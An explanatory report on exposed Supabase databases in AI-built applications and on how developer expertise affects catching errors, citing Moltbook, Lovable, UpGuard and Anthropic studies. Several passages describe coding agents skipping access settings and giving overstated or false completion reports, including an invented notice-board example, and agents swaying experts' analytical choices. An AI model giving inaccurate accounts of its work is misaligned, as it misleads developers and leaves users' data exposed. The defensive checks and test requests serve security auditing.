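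The repair took four rounds, and Wiz found new openings between them.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 22:06 | Wiz reports the open `agents` table |
| 23:29 | First fix protects agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Second fix protects messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that strangers can still edit posts |
| 00:44 | Third fix blocks the edits |
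| 00:50 | Wiz finds three more open tables, including the sign-up list |
| 01:00 | Final fix protects all tables |

Wiz traces the exposure to "a single Supabase configuration setting". That is a fair description of the cause but it makes the repair sound simpler than it was. Developers turn on RLS one table at a time, and each table needs rules that suit its data. Posts were meant to be public, so Moltbook couldn't just close that table. It needed a rule that let visitors read posts without letting them edit any. An invented version would look like this:

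```sql
alter table public.posts enable row level security;

create policy "anyone may read posts"
on public.posts for select to anon using (true);
```

Here `true` is the right condition because the policy covers only reading. With no policy for updates, a stranger's attempt to edit a post would match no rows. After the second fix, someone who tested only whether strangers could read the protected tables would have found nothing wrong, even though strangers could still edit every post.

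Moltbook also had no limit on how fast anyone could register agents, and Wiz counted about 88 agents for every human owner. The missing registration limit resembles the missing login limits in Ong and Vikati's builds.

Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the open database independently, and 404 Media reported on it in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*. Two independent discoveries so soon after the site became popular suggest that the fault was easy to find. Wiz doesn't say whether anyone used the fault maliciously.

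Schlicht's statement makes Moltbook the clearest case of an exposure in an AI-written application. But Wiz doesn't name the agent or provide the prompts or final messages, so we don't know whether the agent said nothing about access rules, claimed they were in place, or advised Schlicht to add them before launch.

### The Lovable exposure of 2025

Ten months earlier, the same kind of fault had turned up in many applications at once. Lovable, a Swedish company, lets people without technical training create websites by describing them. It offered its customers an easy connection to Supabase instead of building databases itself.

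Albergotti (2025) reports in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that on 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer, an employee of Lovable's competitor Replit, looked at Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns a LinkedIn page into a personal website. He could see the email addresses of about 500 users. The next day, he and a colleague, Kody Low, scanned 1,645 applications featured on Lovable's site. In 170 of them (10.3%), anyone could access users' information, including names, email addresses, financial information and secret keys for AI services that a stranger could have used to run up charges.

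The applications ran mostly in the browser and sent their database requests from there. Palmer (2025), in *CVE-2025-48757*, explains that the RLS policies often didn't match what the application was supposed to allow. In terms of the to-do application, Ana's page might send the first of these requests, and a stranger could send the second:

```
/rest/v1/todos?select=*&user_id=eq.<Ana's ID>
/rest/v1/todos?select=*
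```

The first request asks for Ana's tasks only, so her page looks private. But the filter is part of the request, so the sender can remove it. Unless a policy in the database applies the same restriction, the second request returns everyone's tasks. Palmer reports that attackers could also write data to some projects. According to Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained*, the scan found 303 endpoints without proper RLS across the 170 projects.

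Palmer and Low worked for a competitor, which gave them a reason to look for faults in Lovable's products. That matters little for the individual findings, since anyone who queries an open table gets the same result. The sample is a bigger limitation, because applications that a company chooses to showcase may be better or worse protected than the rest.

#### Who was responsible

Palmer alerted Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, and says the company told him there was no issue. When the flaw became public in late May, Lovable wrote on X that it was "not yet where we want to be in terms of security" and would keep improving.

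The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-48757. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a copy of the entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. According to the entry, Lovable disputes it, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data.

Lovable has a point, because only the customer knows which data should be private. An agent can't always infer this from a list of features, as the ambiguous document portal in Datadog's experiment showed. But Lovable sells to people who may never have heard of RLS, and they can't take responsibility for a setting they don't know exists. Lovable could ask them who should see each kind of record, then write the policy from their answers.

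#### What changed afterwards

Supabase began turning on row-level security (RLS) automatically for tables created in its dashboard only after Palmer's report, according to Infobae's *Hallan 16 mil bases de datos de Supabase que exponen contraseñas* (2026). That default usually doesn't apply to coding agents' tables because the agents create them through code.

Lovable applications that expose data are still easy to find. The German security firm Crissy Field collected 159,041 Lovable projects from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found that 34,545 used Supabase. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports that 24,664 of these (71.4%) returned database records to a visitor without a login. The researchers sent only read requests, using the key in each page. Lovable responded that the findings reflect a wider problem with how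 Supabase users set up their databases.

Many applications have records that anyone should be able to read, such as a restaurant's menu, so the 71.4% isn't a rate of harmful exposure. Readable email addresses are a better sign of trouble, and Crissy Field found them on 7,403 sites, or 21.4% of those using Supabase. Some of these may have been public contact addresses, but some sites exposed data that clearly wasn't meant for strangers. One service provider's database returned more than 1,000 passport records, and a lifestyle forum exposed 80,000 user profiles and more than 200,000 chat messages.

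The 21.4% share is higher than the 10.3% in Palmer and Low's scan, but this doesn't show that Lovable applications became less safe. Palmer and Low counted all applications in their sample, whether or not they used a database, while the 21.4% covers only projects on Supabase. The 7,403 sites are 4.7% of all 159,041 projects.

### More than 16,000 open Supabase databases

The largest database scan so far, *Everything Everywhere: Systemic Data Exposure in Supabase Apps*, covers applications from any source, not only AI-built ones. UpGuard, a security company, published it on 23 September 2026, according to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*.

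UpGuard began with about 300,000 web domains that showed signs of using Supabase. Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* says UpGuard found them through BuiltWith, a service that identifies the technology behind websites, and through JavaScript files from sites in Google's Chrome UX Report. According to Antipov's *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (2026), the researchers took the project address and public key from a site's code and tried to read a table called `users`. If no such table existed, the error message sometimes named another table that they could read.

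UpGuard found 16,326 databases with readable tables, or about 5.4 for every 100 domains. The rate is rough because UpGuard counted domains at the start and databases at the end, and several domains can share one database.

The test probably missed some exposures. If a developer had protected `users` but left `orders` open, the request for `users` would have returned an empty list or a refusal and revealed nothing about `orders`. The test could also have counted deliberately public tables, such as a member directory, as exposures.

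UpGuard judged how serious the exposures were mostly from table and column names, without downloading all the data. More than half of the databases appeared to hold personal data (9,104, or 55.8%, according to Abbi Labs, which sells scans of AI-built applications). A smaller share had fields for passwords or login tokens, and a few had fields that looked like bank card details. These are counts of likely contents, because a column called `passport_number` might be empty or hold test data.

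UpGuard's researchers examined a few databases more closely and confirmed that they held real data. An Indian adult content site exposed data on 65,467 users, including passport and driving licence details and more than 100,000 private messages. A service for people moving to Canada had almost 5,000 customer records and stored 884 passwords in plain text. A database linked to an African consulate in France held details of 25,000 people, including the emergency housing where they lived. UpGuard notified the owners of applications where it had confirmed a substantial exposure.

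#### Which settings were wrong

Many of the open tables had no RLS. Clubic reports that in other cases, the developers had turned RLS on but written poor policies, or had treated the public key as if it were secret. UpGuard caught some of the poor policies because it tried to read the data instead of checking whether RLS was on.

According to Infobae, Supabase's head of information security, Bil Harmer, told TechCrunch that Supabase projects are "secure by default" and that customers control their configuration. He also said that Supabase had not had access to UpGuard's research. "Secure by default" is accurate for tables created in the dashboard, but not for tables that an agent creates with SQL in an older project.

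Supabase's new default grants don't change the permissions on existing tables, as Antipov points out, so the owners of the databases that UpGuard found will have to close them themselves.

### How the definition of a flaw changes the rate

Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) reports a far higher rate, with at least one vulnerability in 1,046 of the 1,072 applications. The security vendor crawled 65,643 web addresses and scanned applications that used Supabase and came from Lovable, V0, Bolt.new, Replit or Windsurf. About half of the findings were low severity or informational, and only 173 applications (16.1%) had a critical finding.

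Infobae, citing UpGuard's report, mentions an earlier scan of 1,072 AI-assisted applications that found 39 with tables readable through the public key. This is probably Symbiotic's scan, which covered the same number of applications. If so, 98% of the applications in that sample had a flaw, and 3.6% had a readable table.

The table below compares only the results on open data.

| Scan | Applications or domains | What counted as open | Result |
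|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer and Low, 2025 | 1,645 featured on Lovable's site | Anyone could get information about users | 170 (10.3%) |
| Crissy Field | 34,545 Lovable projects on Supabase | A visitor could read email addresses | 7,403 (21.4%) |
| Symbiotic, 2026 | 1,072 from five AI tools, on Supabase | The public key could read tables | 39 (3.6%) |
| UpGuard, 2026 | About 300,000 domains with signs of Supabase | The public key could read a table | 16,326 databases (about 5.4 per 100 domains) |

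Crissy Field's rate is almost six times Symbiotic's, although both looked at AI-built applications on Supabase. The difference may come from the choice of applications or from how many tables each scanner tried. No single percentage describes how often AI-built applications expose data until someone runs the same test on both samples. The scans show that thousands of live applications expose data and that finding them takes little skill.

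### The 380,000 public applications

In May 2026 the Israeli security company Red Access gave journalists a much larger count of 380,000 public "assets" made on Replit, Netlify, Lovable and Base44 (Axios, *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*, 2026). About 5,000 of them (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data.

The 380,000 figure is the number of items that anyone could open, not the number of leaks. Most websites are meant to be public, and a Base44 spokesperson argued that a publicly accessible application is no more evidence of a breach than a public web page. Base44 also said that the owners of two of the supposedly exposed applications had made them public on purpose.

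The smaller number is also uncertain. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, which summarises a WIRED report, says that Red Access found more than 5,000 applications with essentially no authentication or other security controls, and that close to 2,000 of them appeared to expose private data. Axios reports that all of the roughly 5,000 contained sensitive data. Neither article explains how Red Access chose the applications or decided what was sensitive, so these figures can't be used to estimate a rate of exposure.

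Axios independently confirmed some of the cases by checking several applications, where it found internal financial information from a Brazilian bank, details of active clinical trials in the UK, and full customer-service conversations from a cabinet supplier. Several applications it had viewed were no longer accessible after the companies received notice. Lovable and Base44 complained that Red Access hadn't given them the web addresses they needed to investigate.

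These exposures may involve a different setting from the database rules at Moltbook. According to the researchers, some of the tools made an application public unless the user changed it to private. An agent could therefore write correct code for an internal dashboard, and the platform could still publish it where anyone can open it. If the agent also controlled publication, it skipped a setting, but the platform's default is a better explanation if the user published the application with a button.

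### Tracing an exposure to an agent

A scanner can show that a stranger can read a table, but not how the table came to be open. The agent may have left RLS off because nobody mentioned access rules. It may have turned RLS on, and the developer may have turned it off later to fix an empty page. Or the developer may have copied the table from an older project without using an agent.

Sometimes the platform is at fault, rather than the agent or the developer. CERT Coordination Center's *Adalo Database API Enables Cross-App User Data Extraction* (2026) describes a flaw in Adalo, a platform for building applications without code. Any logged-in user could retrieve full user data from any Adalo application, however its developer had configured it. The flaw affected more than a million applications, and their developers could not prevent it. A scanner that only counted exposed applications would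 have recorded each one as a separate failure, even though they all had the same cause.

Clubic quotes UpGuard's researchers as saying that the common feature of the exposed sites is that AI coding agents created them without the humans being aware of the configuration. This claim goes further than their scan allows. According to Origo's *Több mint 16 ezer adatbázis maradt nyitva* (2026), the researchers also stress that their results don't show that AI built all of the more than 16,000 systems. Nor can a scan establish what the owners knew, since an agent may have warned them about missing access rules in a message that they never read.

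#### The base rate

Clubic, citing BleepingComputer, reports that people create more than 60% of new Supabase databases with AI help. If agents and humans made the same mistakes equally often, about 60% of the open databases in this group would still involve AI. Finding that most open databases were AI-built therefore wouldn't alone show that agents make exposure more likely.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 databases involve AI and 400 don't. If 5% of each group is open, 30 open databases involve AI and 20 don't, so those involving AI make up 60% of the open ones. If the rate is 10% with AI and 5% without, the counts are 60 and 20, and the share is 75%. Doubling the risk would therefore raise the share by only 15 percentage points. To detect a doubling like this, UpGuard would need to know how people built both the open databases and the protected ones.

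#### Comparisons with human-built applications

None of these scans has a comparison group of applications built without AI. There is some evidence that human developers make the same mistake. DeepStrike (2025), a security firm, found that hundreds of organisations, and possibly thousands, appeared to use Supabase in ways that left them exposed, including notable start-ups, medium-sized businesses and some large enterprises. DeepStrike doesn't say how these organisations built their applications, so some may have used agents too.

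According to Clubic, UpGuard also observed better practices among European developers, which it attributes to data protection law, and more leaks in developing countries. Clubic gives no regional totals, so the higher number of leaks could reflect a higher number of Supabase applications. If the difference is real and developers in both places use similar agents, something other than the agents must explain it, such as how carefully people review the work.

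In the closest existing comparison, Baumann and colleagues found that vibe-coded commits had almost four times as many scanner findings per line as human-written code. They scanned code and did not test live databases, so the ratio may not hold for exposed databases.

Supabase could make a better comparison than any outside researcher because it hosts the databases and can see whether RLS is on and what each policy allows, without guessing table names. If the 60% figure comes from its own records, it may also know which databases involve AI. It could then compare databases of the same age that hold similar data, since an old test project and a new shop with thousands of customers don't carry the same risk.

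Even this would not show what the agents reported, so researchers would have to ask the owners. Claude Code saves its transcripts on the developer's machine, so an owner notified about an open table may still have the session in which an agent created it. A team that already notifies owners, as UpGuard did, could ask for that transcript and check whether the agent turned RLS on and what it told the developer when it finished.

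## How a developer's expertise affects what gets caught

The developer who ran the session gets the first chance to notice a database table left open. Developers who understand access rules should notice more of these problems than those who don't, but there is little direct evidence for this. The largest study of expertise and coding agents measured whether sessions succeeded. Smaller studies measured how far professionals follow an agent's preferences, how often people question polished output, and how much developers learn while an AI helps with their code. None of these studies counted how many skipped settings or false completion reports people caught, so they offer only indirect evidence about either failure.

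### Expertise and success in 400,000 sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that some 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It looked at how precisely the user framed directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and which of the two tended to correct the other.

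The rating measures how well someone knows the task, not their job title. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catch the case it gets wrong at the end of the month.

Other classifiers judged how each session ended. They counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved their goal and the transcript contained at least one piece of hard evidence for it, such as a matching commit, a passing test suite or the user's explicit confirmation. They counted a session as having hit trouble if the transcript contained clear evidence of failure, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a dissatisfied user.

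| Outcome | Novice | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| Failed after trouble with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

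Experts may choose easier or different tasks. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, from users in the same broad occupation group.

The rate of verified success is 18 percentage points higher for experts than for novices, and about 13 points higher for intermediates than for novices. A working grasp of the task seems to bring most of the benefit of expertise, at least for getting the work finished.

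Job titles mattered less. In sessions that changed code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than the software group, though Anthropic notes that they may just be more likely to tell the agent when they have what they wanted.

The researchers also found that, on average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write and which commands to run. Access rules involve both. Whether Ben may see Ana's tasks is a planning decision, while the grants and policies that keep him out are mostly execution decisions. If the user never brings up who may see the tasks, the agent has to decide that as well as how to enforce it.

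A typical novice prompt led Claude to take about five actions and produce 600 words of output, while an expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts therefore had more work to review each time the agent stopped, so expertise doesn't mean closer supervision of each step.

### Why an open table can count as success

These results don't show that experts catch about twice as many security errors, and they can't, partly because of how the study measured expertise. Correcting Claude was one of the signals that raised a user's expertise rating, so a finding that experts correct more errors than novices would be true partly by definition.

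Requests for verification also affect both the expertise rating and the measure of success. A user who tells Claude to run the tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, the session has verifiable evidence of success. Two users with the same knowledge could receive different ratings and different outcomes because one of them typed "run the tests". Researchers could avoid this by giving users a short quiz before the session, or by rating expertise from the first message alone.

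The success measure has a more serious weakness for security. Suppose an agent builds the to-do application with row-level security (RLS) off. The one-account test passes, the agent commits the code, and the user thanks it. All three count as evidence of success, even though anyone can read the table. A user who believes the agent's overstated report may even confirm that the work succeeded, which would turn a judged success into a verified one.

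When a user notices the exposed table and objects, the objection adds to the evidence of failure, so that session can score worse than one in which nobody noticed. If novices miss more exposures, their success rates include more hidden failures, and the real gap between novices and experts is wider than the reported one. But the overlap in the expertise rating probably inflates the reported gap, so overall it could be either too narrow or too wide.

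The comparison of troubled sessions has the same problem. Experts' troubled sessions may include faults that a novice wouldn't have pointed out, such as a policy that admits everyone. The 4% and 15% therefore don't necessarily measure recovery from the same kind of trouble.

A language model also made these judgements from transcripts. Anthropic says its classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on most sessions, and that their results varied as expected with independently recorded activity, such as lines of code changed. But a second model can miss the same things as the first, and Advani's judges had trouble telling false success from real success. Requiring a commit or a passing test guards against reports that merely sound confident, but not against a missing access rule, which prevents neither.

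Anthropic was studying its own product, and it benefits commercially if people outside software do almost as well with Claude Code as engineers do. Other researchers can't repeat the analysis on Anthropic's private transcripts, but they could apply the same method to SWE-chat, the public collection from which Anthropic took some of its examples, and see whether the expertise gap appears there too.

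The accountant could know every reconciliation rule without knowing that a visitor can change the ledger without logging in. Claude would rate the session as expert because the user understood the task they described, but security configuration is a separate task within the same session. Such mistakes may matter more as people use agents for more than writing code. Between October and April, the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deployment and configuration, rose from 14% to 21%.

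Researchers could test the effect of expertise directly, without hundreds of thousands of sessions. They could quiz developers on roles, grants and policies, then give them the same finished application with an unprotected database table. Half would receive a completion report claiming that the table is protected, and half would receive one that doesn't mention access. Comparing how often developers find the problem, by quiz score and by report, would show whether security knowledge helps and whether a false claim of protection makes the problem harder to notice than a report that omits the subject.

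### Professionals who followed the agent's preference

Experts might also miss problems because they accept the agent's judgement. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial that tested the usual assumption that experts still make the important decisions when they hand work to an agent. The accompanying paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that 50 specialists in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what) analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent.

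The participants had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand its advisory programme. Along the way they made four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. According to Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, they had to choose:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare farms by adjusting for their levels or by a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time
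- whether to assess all the cooperative's members or only the farms enrolled in the programme
- whether to weight the results by production or count every farm equally

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. The participants didn't know this. The agents had to argue for their option without distorting the data and give it up if the evidence went against it, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

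Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The rate ranged from 81% for which farms to include to 92% for the measure of yield, according to OBOZ.UA's *Чи може ШІ маніпулювати нашими рішеннями*. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other side, but only 6% of the time when it agreed with them. This comparison is the most informative because it shows that many participants changed a stated preference, rather than just accepting the agent's suggestion when they had none.

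The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. Expansion of the programme was recommended by 54% of participants when the agent favoured it, and by 36% when the agent favoured the other option. In the researchers' main analysis, the effect was 17 percentage points and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.069, in a one-sided test according to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*). When they made this recommendation, participants had numerical results and a set minimum for how much the programme had to raise productivity.

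But the agent had already influenced those results. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue using only the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A developer can face a similar chain of decisions. For example, an early choice to let the browser query the database directly determines which access rules the application later needs.

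#### What the trial means for access rules

The trial did not measure skipped settings or false reports. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. TecnoAndroid rightly objects that accepting a sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's own judgement. Participants might have resisted much more if an agent had proposed letting strangers rewrite private tasks. The researchers also deliberately gave the agents strong preferences, as The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* notes, so ordinary agents may have less influence.

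The result applies best to access decisions with more than one defensible answer. Suppose several people share a to-do list, and the developer has to decide whether they can delete each other's tasks. An agent that favors the simpler rule could give a sensible argument for it, and the developer might never seriously consider the alternative. When the agent skips a setting, the developer has even less information, because the agent doesn't present a choice.

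When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. About half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A manager who asks a developer whether the access rules are sound may therefore hear the agent's reasoning and mistake it for an independent opinion.

Some of the trial's results favour working with an agent. Mediafax reports that 3 of the 50 participants with an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with 6 of another 11 analysts who worked without one. The median completion time was 65 minutes with an agent and 90 without. The two groups aren't comparable, because the analysts who worked alone had chosen to do so and had less experience on average. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an expert working alone would have made fewer mistakes.

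#### Whether expertise reduces deference

The trial included only specialists, so it can't show whether novices would have deferred more. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) compared people with different levels of expertise in another field, AI-assisted investment decisions. The 152 participants who rated themselves as beginner or intermediate investors moved further towards the AI's advice than the 88 who rated themselves as advanced or expert (p = 0.034), even though the more expert group rated the AI higher on moral trust.

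This analysis was exploratory and relied on self-rated expertise, and investors differ from developers. Its result is consistent with the trial with analysts if experts defer less but still defer somewhat.

People also follow advice that is plainly wrong. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could respond "I don't know". When participants saw deliberately false suggestions from an AI, they chose that response far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly. Like the question of who can read a database table, these questions had correct answers, but the participants weren't specialists checking work in their own field.

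### Polished output and reduced checking

A developer who knows how to find an open database table still has to decide to check for one. *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index*, an article in The Decoder, describes an analysis of nearly 10,000 conversations with Claude, which produced an artifact such as code, a document or an interactive tool in 12.3% of them.

Users gave more precise instructions in these conversations but were less critical of the result. They were 5.2 percentage points less likely than in other conversations to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts, and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

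These differences are small and have several possible explanations. Users may assume that something is finished because it looks finished. They may care less about factual accuracy when they ask for a page design, or they may test code outside the chat, which the analysis doesn't cover. A developer who copies a database query into a separate test environment and finds a fault there would look uncritical in this data.

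If the first explanation is right, developers may check an application less when it works and comes with a tidy summary, even if its database is open.

Users who refined Claude's work over several messages questioned its reasoning 5.6 times as often as those who accepted the first answer, and pointed out missing context four times as often. Some of this difference follows from what the researchers counted, since questioning an answer is one way of refining it. The comparison also doesn't show that a longer conversation would make a user more careful, because careful users may write more messages.

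The Fluency Index covers chat conversations and measures checking behaviour in general. It doesn't record whether a completion report was false or whether users who checked found anything.

### Learning less while the AI helps

How developers use an agent can also affect their expertise. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on how developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with and without AI assistance. The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python every week for at least a year (InfoQ, 2026). They completed two coding tasks with Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once, and then took a quiz.

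According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, a fairly large difference (Cohen's d of 0.74, p = 0.01). The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why. One likely reason is that participants without AI got more practice with errors. They ran into an average of three each during the tasks, compared with one for participants with AI, according to PPC Land. Some of the errors came from Trio itself and matched quiz topics, so the developers who had to fix them had already worked through part of the material.

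How people used the AI seemed to matter too. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it generate the code scored below 40%. Participants chose their own approach, so the stronger developers may have been the ones who asked about concepts. Randomly assigning participants to an approach would show whether the approach itself affected scores.

The Decoder reports that the researchers worry people who are supposed to check AI-written code may lose, or never develop, the skills to do it. This could easily happen with RLS. A developer who writes an ownership policy by hand will probably see an empty list at some point and have to learn why. If the agent fixes the empty list, the developer may finish the project without learning that grants and policies are separate checks.

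Applying that finding to RLS is an inference, because the experiment didn't test security knowledge or the ability to spot a false report. It measured learning in one short session with one library, and it doesn't show that experienced developers lose skills they already have.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave some participants an assistant based on an early OpenAI code model. Those participants wrote less secure code than participants without it and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Among the people with the assistant, those who trusted it less and worked more on their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities.

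The assistant in that experiment suggested code but did not set up a live system or write a completion report, and models have changed too much since then for its error rates to apply today. It is still worth testing whether developers produce less secure code and feel more confident in it when they use current agents, which also tell them that the work is done.

### Two developers and the same report

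An invented example shows what task expertise could contribute. Two developers, a novice and an expert, each ask an agent to add a notice board to the to-do application. Anyone may read the notices, but only the site's administrator may post or change them. The project has the older default grants, and the agent runs the same commands for both developers:

```sql
create table public.notices (
  id bigint generated always as identity primary key,
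  body text not null
);

alter table public.notices enable row level security;

create policy "notices are public" on public.notices
for all to anon, authenticated using (true);
```

Both developers receive the same completion report, which says that the access rules are done, RLS is on for `notices`, and visitors can read the notices. The last two statements are true, but the first is an overclaim, because the transcript shows a policy that also lets visitors add, change and delete notices. The example therefore contains both a skipped setting, the restriction on writing, and a false completion report.

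The developers ask different questions.

| Developer | Question | Possible answer | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Is it secure? | Yes, RLS is on and a policy controls access | Almost nothing new |
| Novice | Did you test it? | Yes, the page loads and shows the notices | Reading works |
| Expert | Which roles can write to this table? | `anon`, `authenticated` and `service_role` | Visitors without a login can write |
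| Expert | What allows them to? | For `anon` and `authenticated`, the default grants and a policy that covers every operation | Which settings to change |
| Expert | How does the database recognise the administrator? | It doesn't | The rule that the agent never wrote |

A novice who asks "Is it secure?" lets the agent decide what "secure" means. If the agent interprets the question as whether row-level security is on, "yes" is a reasonable answer, and the novice can't tell that the agent used a weak standard. The question also doesn't name a table, role or operation, so the agent can answer without checking any.

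An expert developer can ask the agent "Which roles can write to this table?" and compare the answer with the roles they expect. Only the administrator should be able to post, so `anon` should not be on the list. The agent might still answer incorrectly, for example by checking the grants and forgetting the policy. But its answer would be a specific claim about the database, which the expert can test by sending a write request without logging in.

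The expert's three questions also resemble the signals in Anthropic's rating, because they are precise, tell the agent what to verify, and lead to a correction. Asking them takes fairly little knowledge: reading and writing are separate permissions, `anon` means visitors without a login, and a policy can cover more operations than its name suggests. If most security errors were this simple, a little training might help a great deal, though no one has tested this for access rules. In Anthropic's data, the largest gain similarly came between novice and intermediate.

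A novice could get much of the same information by asking a question in plain language, such as "Can someone who hasn't logged in change a notice?" This works because the question names a person and an action. A team could also have the agent answer such questions every time. Turner recommends using an `AGENTS.md` file, which holds standing instructions for an agent, to make it state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. For a database, the file could require the agent to list who can read, add, change and delete rows in each table.

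The novice would still have to judge the list. If the agent removed `anon` and reported that only authenticated users could post notices, the novice might accept that as correct. The expert would notice that any visitor can become `authenticated` by creating an account.

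## Checks that do not rely on the agent's report

Reading only the agent's report is the weakest check. A developer who asks the agent which roles can write to a table still has to trust the answer. Instead, the developer can send the database a request as someone without permission, read the stored rules, or compare the report with the transcript. The first two checks find skipped settings regardless of the report, and the third finds false reports.

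### Requests from outside the application

An outside-access test sends the requests that a stranger could send. For the to-do application, the tester needs the publishable key and two accounts, Ana's and Ben's, each with a task. A test copy of the database is safer than the live one because one of the requests could change data.

```
# 1. A visitor reads the table
GET /rest/v1/todos?select=*
apikey: <publishable key>

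# 2. A visitor adds a task to Ana's list
POST /rest/v1/todos
apikey: <publishable key>
{"task": "outside test", "user_id": "<Ana's ID>"}

# 3. Ben reads the table
GET /rest/v1/todos?select=*
apikey: <publishable key>
Authorization: Bearer <Ben's login token>
```

| Request | Correct answer | Sign of an exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor reads | Error 42501, or an empty list if `anon` still has its grant | Any task |
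| Visitor adds a task | Error 42501 | The database accepts it |
| Ben reads | "renew passport" only | "book blood test" |

The answers differ because a policy hides existing rows silently but rejects a forbidden new row with an error, as PostgreSQL's *CREATE POLICY* explains.

The easiest mistake is to test on an empty table, which returns an empty list to everyone, whether or not it is protected. The tester should therefore send the read request as Ana first and confirm that her task comes back.

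A visitor's write request that leaves out `user_id` fails even when row-level security (RLS) is off. The column can't be empty, and it defaults to the ID of the logged-in user, which a visitor doesn't have. The error code is then 23502, for a missing value, but a tester who counts any error as a pass would conclude that an open table is protected. Including Ana's real ID in the request avoids this.

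Testing with the wrong access can also give misleading results. A browser logged in as Ana doesn't show what a visitor can access. The secret key and the dashboard's SQL editor normally skip row-level rules, so they make a protected table look open. Ben's request also has to go straight to the database, because the application's page may hide Ana's tasks even if the database would return them to him.

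A correct refusal of access can also look like a bug. In the example in Supabase's notice on grants (2026), error 42501 comes with a hint containing the command that would let `anon` read the table. An agent told to clear all errors might run that command.

Ben's request matters most on newer Supabase projects, where a table with RLS off may block signed-out visitors but not signed-in users. Some projects also allow anonymous sign-ins, and Supabase's *Advisors* warns that users who sign in this way also get the `authenticated` role.

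A full test repeats the requests for every table and also tries to change and delete rows. The repair at Moltbook showed that this is necessary. A blocked edit may raise no error, so the tester has to read the task again as Ana to check whether it changed.

The developer can list all the tables, which an outsider usually can't. Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026) announced that from 11 March the public key would no longer give access to the full description of the interface. The change makes table names harder to find but doesn't protect the tables, since a request that names a table still works.

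The same approach works for other settings. Ong and Vikati, for example, sent 20 rapid failed logins to find missing rate limits. But a test covers only the requests the tester sends, and a later change to the database can make a passing result out of date.

### Queries on the stored configuration

Postgres records whether RLS is on for each table, so one query finds every table where it is off:

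```sql
select tablename
from pg_tables
where schemaname = 'public' and not rowsecurity;
```

This check takes seconds and covers tables that an outside tester might forget. But it only shows whether the setting is on, so it misses a policy that gives everyone access.

A second query shows the policies themselves:

```sql
select tablename, policyname, roles, cmd, qual, with_check
from pg_policies
where schemaname = 'public';
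```

The `qual` column holds the `using` condition. For the notice board from the earlier example, `qual` is `true`, the roles are `anon` and `authenticated`, and the command is `ALL`. The `with_check` column is empty, but Postgres applies the `using` condition to new rows when a policy for all operations has no separate condition for them. Searching only `with_check` for `true` would therefore miss that visitors can post notices.

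A correct policy doesn't cancel an open one either. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, the database combines ordinary policies with OR, so a row is visible if any of them admits it. If an agent adds the ownership policy to `todos` but leaves an older "allow access" policy in place, Ben can still read Ana's tasks.

#### What the Security Advisor checks

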